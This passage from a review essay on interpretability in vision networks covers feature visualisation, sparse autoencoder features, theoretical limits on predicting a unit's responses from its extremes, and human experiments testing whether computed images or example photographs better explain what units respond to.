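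*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave examples of small networks that use superposition, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that it definitely occurs in at least some situations. It is harder to prove for a particular unit in a large network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a polysemantic unit is not enough evidence, since such units can arise even when there are no more features than units. For instance, two units could represent cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). Unit 1 would respond equally to both, although each feature could have had its own unit. A single picture of unit 1 would be as misleading here as it would be under superposition.

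### Visualising features instead of units

If features are directions, one can visualise them by maximising combinations of units. In *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic. Random combinations of units also often looked interpretable, though less often than single units. Olah and colleagues admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

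A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from data. It approximates the list a of a layer's activations at one image position as

a ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant list, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A common form of training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus λ Σ fᵢ. The added penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, which fits the assumption that few features are present at once.

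The autoencoder typically computes each fᵢ as a weighted sum of the layer's activations followed by a rectifier. Activation maximisation can then maximise fᵢ instead of a unit's activation, with the same starting points and constraints. The gradient is a weighted sum of the units' gradients. In the example above, maximising the cat feature would produce a cat without a car, because adding the car lowers the feature's value from 1 to 0.5.

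Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used autoencoders to decompose the activations of five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Gorton visualised the features with the method of Olah and colleagues and compared the results with photographs from ten ranges of activation, from weak to strong.

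Earlier researchers could not categorise one second-layer unit, which the autoencoder split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which supports the suspicion but also shows that the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

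Gorton also found new curve-detecting features, several of which cover orientations that the known curve-detecting units missed. Gorton measured responses to artificial curves of known orientation and radius, so this evidence doesn't depend on judging pictures by eye. However, the paper presents selected examples and does not try to show systematically that features are easier to interpret than units.

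Gorton at first trained each autoencoder for the two deepest layers on only one of the layer's parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so these autoencoders must have missed some features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder for a single layer cannot fully separate.

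Zhou and colleagues make a more systematic comparison in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. The four photographs that most activated one unit of their DINOv3 network had varied subjects, and three methods produced drastically different pictures for it, often showing only textures. Zhou and colleagues then compared 100 random units with 100 random features, and GPT-5.4 found a clear shared concept in the four generated images far more often for features than for units.

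Both groups used the same sampler, so the diffusion model alone cannot explain the difference. The test is also well suited to detecting unrelated things, since four images of one object in different poses would share a clear concept but a mixture of cats and cars would not. But this was a small pilot with a single automatic rater, and the images for about a quarter of the features shared no clear concept.

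A unit can also be divided without a sparse autoencoder. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues (2025) split a channel that responded to several concepts into separate channels, which gave clearer visualisations. They distinguished the concepts by the patterns of activation that reached the channel from earlier layers, then rewired the trained network without retraining it.

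### Whether a feature has a single preferred stimulus

In 2009, different starting points mostly led to the same picture for a given unit. Sparse autoencoders do not restore this result in general. Each feature is a weighted sum of activations followed by a rectifier, which makes it a unit in one additional layer. Anything that gives a deep unit several peaks, such as pooling in the layers below, can therefore give a feature several peaks too. Training rewards accurate and sparse descriptions of activations, and neither accuracy nor sparsity requires a feature to respond to only one image.

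The evidence suggests that features reduce the mixing of unrelated things, but variation in pose and some differences in appearance remain. One example is a DINOv3 feature that responded to both tennis courts and tennis balls. *SALVE* describes another in a small classifier, where a "tower" feature responds to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches. Whether one describes the feature as responding to a single shape or to two kinds of object, a picture of a church tower alone would not lead most people to think of petrol pumps.

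An autoencoder can also sometimes separate different looks. One of Gorton's units, which responded to boundaries and especially to those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one for fur. The amount of splitting depends on the number of features and the strength of the penalty, much as the number of facets in the 2016 method depends on k.

Recent work often applies activation maximisation to features. In *SALVE*, the search for a "golf ball" feature first produced circular shapes and then objects with the texture of a golf ball. "Golf ball" was also one of the network's classes, so maximising that class's output unit might have produced much the same picture. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains features shared by several vision networks, then computes a separate picture of the same feature for each network. Differences between these pictures may show what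 each network associates with the feature, but they could also arise because the searches reached different peaks. The comparison is therefore convincing only if searches from several starting points for the same network give similar pictures.

A clear picture can also make a feature seem simpler than it is. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the image patches where a vision transformer feature is most active often do not cause the activation, though people often name features after those patches. One feature seemed to detect an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Activation maximisation has an advantage here because its gradient covers every pixel that influences the feature.

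None of this tests consistency in the 2009 sense, which is whether different random starts produce the same image. Gorton shows one computed image per feature and does not compare starts. Zhou and colleagues made four images per feature, but their sampler adds noise at every step, so the images would differ even if the feature had a single peak. A direct test would run activation maximisation from nine or more random starts, for both features and units of the same layer and under the same constraints, and count the distinct results.

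## What the images reveal about responses to photographs

The accuracy of a picture depends on how well it lets people predict a unit's responses to new photographs. Researchers have worked out mathematically when such predictions are possible and have asked people to make them.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ask how much an observer can learn about a unit from only the two images that produce its highest and lowest activations. They assume a perfect search finds these images, and they give the observer both images and their activations. The observer then has to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

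An observer who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most kinds of function, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

A single-pixel image shows why. Suppose units A and B both have their lowest activation, 0, for a black pixel and their highest, 1, for a white one. As the pixel brightens, A stays at 0 until half brightness and then rises steadily to 1, while B rises steadily to 1 by half brightness and then stays there.

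| Pixel value | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two units share their extremes (a slight slope in the flat stretches would make each extreme unique). At a pixel value of 0.5, however, A is at its minimum and B is at its maximum, so any prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help the observer, because a few rectifiers can compute either function. Knowing that the activation never falls as the pixel gets brighter doesn't help either.

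Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of such assumptions:

| What the observer knows about the function | Can the observer predict the activation closely? | Can the observer tell if it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that a trained network computes it | No | No |
| It never falls as pixels get brighter, or it consists of linear pieces | No | No |
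| It is convex, so its slope never decreases | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | Not always | Not always |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

The row on weighted sums of several pixels is consistent with the fact that a first-layer unit's preferred stimulus is its own filter, because the two results assume different limits on the image. Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary between 0 and 1, so the search sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1. A unit with weights 3 and 4 and no bias then has its highest activation, 7, when both pixels are 1, and its lowest, 0, when both are 0. A unit with weights 1 and 6 has the same extremes but responds differently to most other images.

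A constraint can make a picture more informative as well as distort it. Fixing the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, preserves the missing information. With a norm of 10, the unit with weights 3 and 4 has its highest activation, 50, at pixel values of 6 and 8, and its lowest, −50, at −6 and −8. The ratio of the two pixels gives the ratio of the weights, the range of activations gives their overall size, and the midpoint of that range gives the bias. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that constraining the search could make weighted sums predictable.

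These theorems rule out guaranteed predictions for deeper units, but they do not show that predictions usually fail. For every unit that an observer predicts correctly, there is another possible function with the same extremes that the observer would get wrong. Training might rarely produce the misleading function, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. The theorems also require the observer to be right about every possible image, including noise, but most people want to predict responses to photographs.

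The argument also applies to example photographs. Two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still differ near them, so the theorems are no reason to prefer photographs to computed images.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should find the more linear units of a network easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, starting activation maximisation from photographs that already excited each unit. They measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a first-layer unit because its gradient never changes. In an earlier experiment, people had tended to predict responses better for units with smaller angles at the start of the search (rank correlation −0.36). The relation weakened over the full 512 steps and was absent for a second measure of linearity, so the team considers the evidence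 preliminary.

### Whether the network processes the pictures like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues also compared how a network processes computed images and photographs. They used output units of GoogLeNet, because each corresponds to a known class, and computed ten images for each of ten random classes with the method of Olah and colleagues. In every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the units' activations for a computed image and for a photograph of the same class. This correlation is 1 if ordering the units by activation gives the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two sets of activations are unrelated.

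After rescaling, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs and 0.10 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph. If a computed image of a cat has a correlation of 0.15 with the cat photographs, it scores (0.15 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.25.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the computed images scored close to 0, meaning that an image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The scores rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but they argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should react similarly to the image and to photographs. They conclude that the computed images do not explain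 how the network processes photographs.

The test supports a narrower conclusion because it compares activations position by position. A picture with cats' faces scattered across it could activate the same channels as a photograph and still score poorly. Objects also vary in position between photographs, but photographers tend to place them near the centre. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout. The test also covers only class units and one way of computing pictures.

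Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass this test automatically, since the network processes them like other photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing would not by itself make a method trustworthy. They and others have shown that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### Choosing between two photographs

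A person could learn something useful from a picture even if the network processes it unusually. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, again using GoogLeNet and the method of Olah and colleagues.

In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, usually nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The references were either computed images or photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one with very high activation and one with very low activation, and had to choose the one with high activation, which guessing would get right half the time.

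The first experiment tested 45 channels on ten people who knew about convolutional networks. The second tested 80 channels on 23 people, ten of them experts, and varied the number and kind of reference images. The margins below are two standard errors:

| References | Correct with computed images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
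| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One high, second experiment | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Computed images were informative, since participants in the first experiment did little better than chance without references. But photographs were more informative in both experiments. If participants know the answer in a fraction k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, participants in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of trials with computed images and 84% with photographs. With a single image, as in most of the 2009 pictures, the figures drop to 28% and 46%.

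Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident in their correct answers. Experts did no better than other people. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels chosen because their pictures looked interpretable than for random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This partly eases the concern that published pictures are unrepresentative, although only nine of the 45 channels in that comparison were hand-picked.

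Some participants found the computed images intuitive, while others found them exhausting to work with or could not match them to any familiar concept.

Example photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to understand how a network treats natural inputs. They also acknowledge making the task as easy as possible. In the main conditions, the correct photograph ranked between about 91st and 110th out of 50,000 in how strongly it activated the channel, and the wrong one was among the 20 that activated it least. The results are therefore an upper estimate of how well people could predict responses to more typical photographs.

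### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose the right photograph without knowing what in it excites the unit. Suppose a unit responds to fur, and nearly all the photographs that excite it show dogs. Someone who concludes from these examples that the unit detects dogs will almost always choose correctly, because the right photograph usually shows a dog too. Computed images are supposed to help avoid this mistake. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

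In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered.

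The team tested five kinds of reference image, each with 50 people recruited online.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine computed images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, alone, mixed with computed images, or blurred outside one patch | between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 5% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

The abstract gives 68% for computed images, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Computed images helped a little, as did everything else. Photographs lost their earlier advantage over computed images, leaving neither type ahead. The margins are wide enough that a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

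People did better than chance without references because general knowledge about photographs helps. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right in about 63% of trials, and so would always choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area. With references, people were right only about four percentage points more often than these rules.

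Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. Two of the researchers completed all the trials and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. Scores were close to chance on many channels, but a few channels were easy, such as one whose references and test photographs shared a yellow and black pattern.

This is the most direct evidence on causes, but the task has limits. A square of 90 × 90 pixels covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image, so it may hide a dog's eyes and the rest of its face together. A participant who knew the unit responds only to eyes would then do no better than one who thought it responds to faces. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that future tests change the photographs more precisely. They also found that participants shown computed images agreed relatively little with one another, which they attribute to people's greater familiarity with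 photographs.

### Larger networks and larger datasets

Borowski's and Zimmermann's teams both used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. One might expect later networks to be easier to interpret, because larger networks have more units and less need for superposition, and networks trained on more images tend to make decisions more like people's.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks, using the task of choosing between two photographs. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

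Neither larger networks nor larger datasets improved the results. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. With computed images, people were less accurate for networks that were better at classifying photographs. Photographs helped more than computed images for all seven convolutional networks. The team did not compute images for the two vision transformers because it found a step in Ghiasi and colleagues' method hard to justify.

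The method may partly explain why computed images did poorly on newer networks. Researchers had developed it mainly on GoogLeNet, and its settings may not suit other architectures. To make the comparison fairer, the team chose two settings for each network, the number of steps and how strongly to reward differences between the pictures, so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree. They kept the rest of the method the same.

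The 2023 experiment also provides a check on the claim that adversarial training makes computed images more informative, which Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye. The clearer images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people predict responses significantly more than images from the ordinary version did, and more than those from any other convolutional network except GoogLeNet, although photographs still helped much more.

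Even the 80% figure applies only to easy trials, which used photographs with extreme activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations. Someone who can tell the photographs that activate a unit most from those that activate it least may therefore know little about how it responds to the many photographs in between.

The experiment varied the size of the network and the dataset but not the size of the images, so it does not test the 2009 prediction about larger images. It does count against the hope that larger networks would be easier to understand unit by unit.

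### What people can guess from uninformative examples

To find out how much an explanation helps, one has to know how well people would do without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

By this measure, the computed images in the covered-photograph experiment were worth 7 percentage points, although 67% sounds much better than that.

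Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked whether the 2023 task had a hidden baseline of this sort. They repeated it for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 for the unit. These photographs show almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people should have been right about 50% of the time, but they were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people). Both results were significantly above chance.

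Participants could still see the weakly activating photographs and rule out the option that resembled them. If these all showed corn, for example, the photograph without corn was the better guess. This strategy works better for some networks than others, so raw accuracy is not a fair comparison. In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, the order reversed.

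| Network | Accuracy in 2023 | Accuracy with middling examples | Difference | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline and so had less room to improve. The last column divides the difference by the distance from the baseline to 100%, which makes the two networks almost equal. The control undermines the 2023 order of these two networks, but it does not show that the transformer is easier to interpret. Testing whether the lack of a scaling effect also holds would require a control for all nine networks.

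If weakly activating photographs make it easier to rule out an answer than weakly activating computed images do, this could explain some of the photographs' advantage. It cannot explain all of it, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage with only strongly activating references.

Colin and colleagues also describe how, in 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced people's judgements with an automatic measure of how similar images look. The measure correlated with the human results. Differences between networks on this measure came mainly from a minority of units that were very hard to interpret, which the researchers linked to superposition.

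### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues used tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They also studied sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, because superposition affects units in some networks more than in others and can hide differences between the networks.

They compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. For each of 559 photographs, the team chose the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. This gave between 500 and 1,300 different features per network, all from its last layer or the one before.

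For each feature, participants saw an image computed with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it was active. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Of about 440 people recruited, 377 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used about 13,400 of their responses.

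The score for a click, called localizability, depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let p be the proportion of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and p_μ the corresponding proportion for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average activity therefore scores 0.5, and a click on the most active pixel scores 1. If the average activity is higher than that of 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel more active than 85% of them scores 0.75.

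The team scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is how well the description matches the most active parts of the nine photographs, according to CLIP, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, according to a language model. The table gives median scores, with localizability out of 100:

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
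|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The gap was large for DINOv2 and SigLIP. DINOv3 and CLIP came close to the smaller ViT-S on localizability, so training on a broad collection does not always make features much harder to locate.

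People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate and people agreed least about what they represented. Someone who chose a network because its features seemed clear could therefore easily choose badly. A participant's feeling that they understand a picture is also weak evidence that the picture is accurate.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well the networks classified photographs, divided them into labelled regions or grouped the parts of an object. The correlation between classification and localizability was −0.48, but with only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. All the correlations with classification and region labelling were negative, so the experiment cannot rule out that more capable networks are somewhat harder to interpret. The results count against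 the idea that interpretability improves automatically with performance.

Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. This property, called locality, had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability. Part of that correlation could be circular, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality and to score the clicks. However, the scoring rule does not obviously favour concentrated features. The average value in their heatmaps usually exceeds a larger share of the pixel values, so a click at a given percentile earns a lower score. The networks also stayed in broadly the same order when the researchers scored the clicks with a different kind of heatmap. Locality also correlated with agreement between descriptions (0.82).

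This finding is relevant to the idea that local connections make units easier to visualise, because some vision transformers learn local features even without limited receptive fields. DINOv3 was trained in a way that encourages this, and its features were easier to locate than DINOv2's. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that locality was the reason.

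The experiment cannot show how much the computed image contributed. Participants saw it together with the photographs and heatmaps, and they might have done just as well without it, because the heatmaps alone give strong hints about where to click. The high localizability of ViT-B's features is therefore not evidence that MACO's pictures are accurate. Removing the computed image for half the participants and comparing the two groups' scores would measure its contribution.

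### The case for computed images

Given these results, example photographs are the better starting point for predicting which photographs excite a unit. Computing images has to be justified by other things that it does better than photographs.

A computed image can show a pattern without its usual surroundings, which can help separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. The experiments so far have tested this advantage only roughly. A better test would use photographs in which the likely cause and the things that usually accompany it appear separately. For the unit that responds to fur, these could include a fur coat and a hairless dog. Someone who had learned "fur" from computed images would then choose differently from someone who had learned "dog" from example photographs. If computed images gave no advantage even in this test, the claim that they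 isolate causes would be hard to defend.

Computed images can also show responses that no photograph in a collection would produce, such as a response to a texture that rarely occurs in nature. Borowski's and Zimmermann's teams tested participants only on photographs, so they could not have detected this benefit. It matters little for understanding how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, but more for finding unusual inputs on which a network fails.

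The results might also improve with better pictures. The two experiments on GoogLeNet used Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. Zhou and colleagues later got higher ratings with a diffusion model, but their raters judged only whether the images shared a clear concept. To show that these pictures are more accurate, people would have to use them to predict responses to new photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using computed images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with photographs and other methods. In the experiment with covered photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four computed images helped participants no more than either kind alone. But participants had to answer from what they saw, whereas a researcher can test an idea on edited photographs before relying on it.

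For this purpose, a picture only has to suggest correct ideas that the researcher would otherwise have missed, even if the picture itself isn't accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a related measure, which compares how often people fix a network's errors with and without an explanation. None of these experiments measured that, so they don't show whether computed images help researchers find and correct mistakes.
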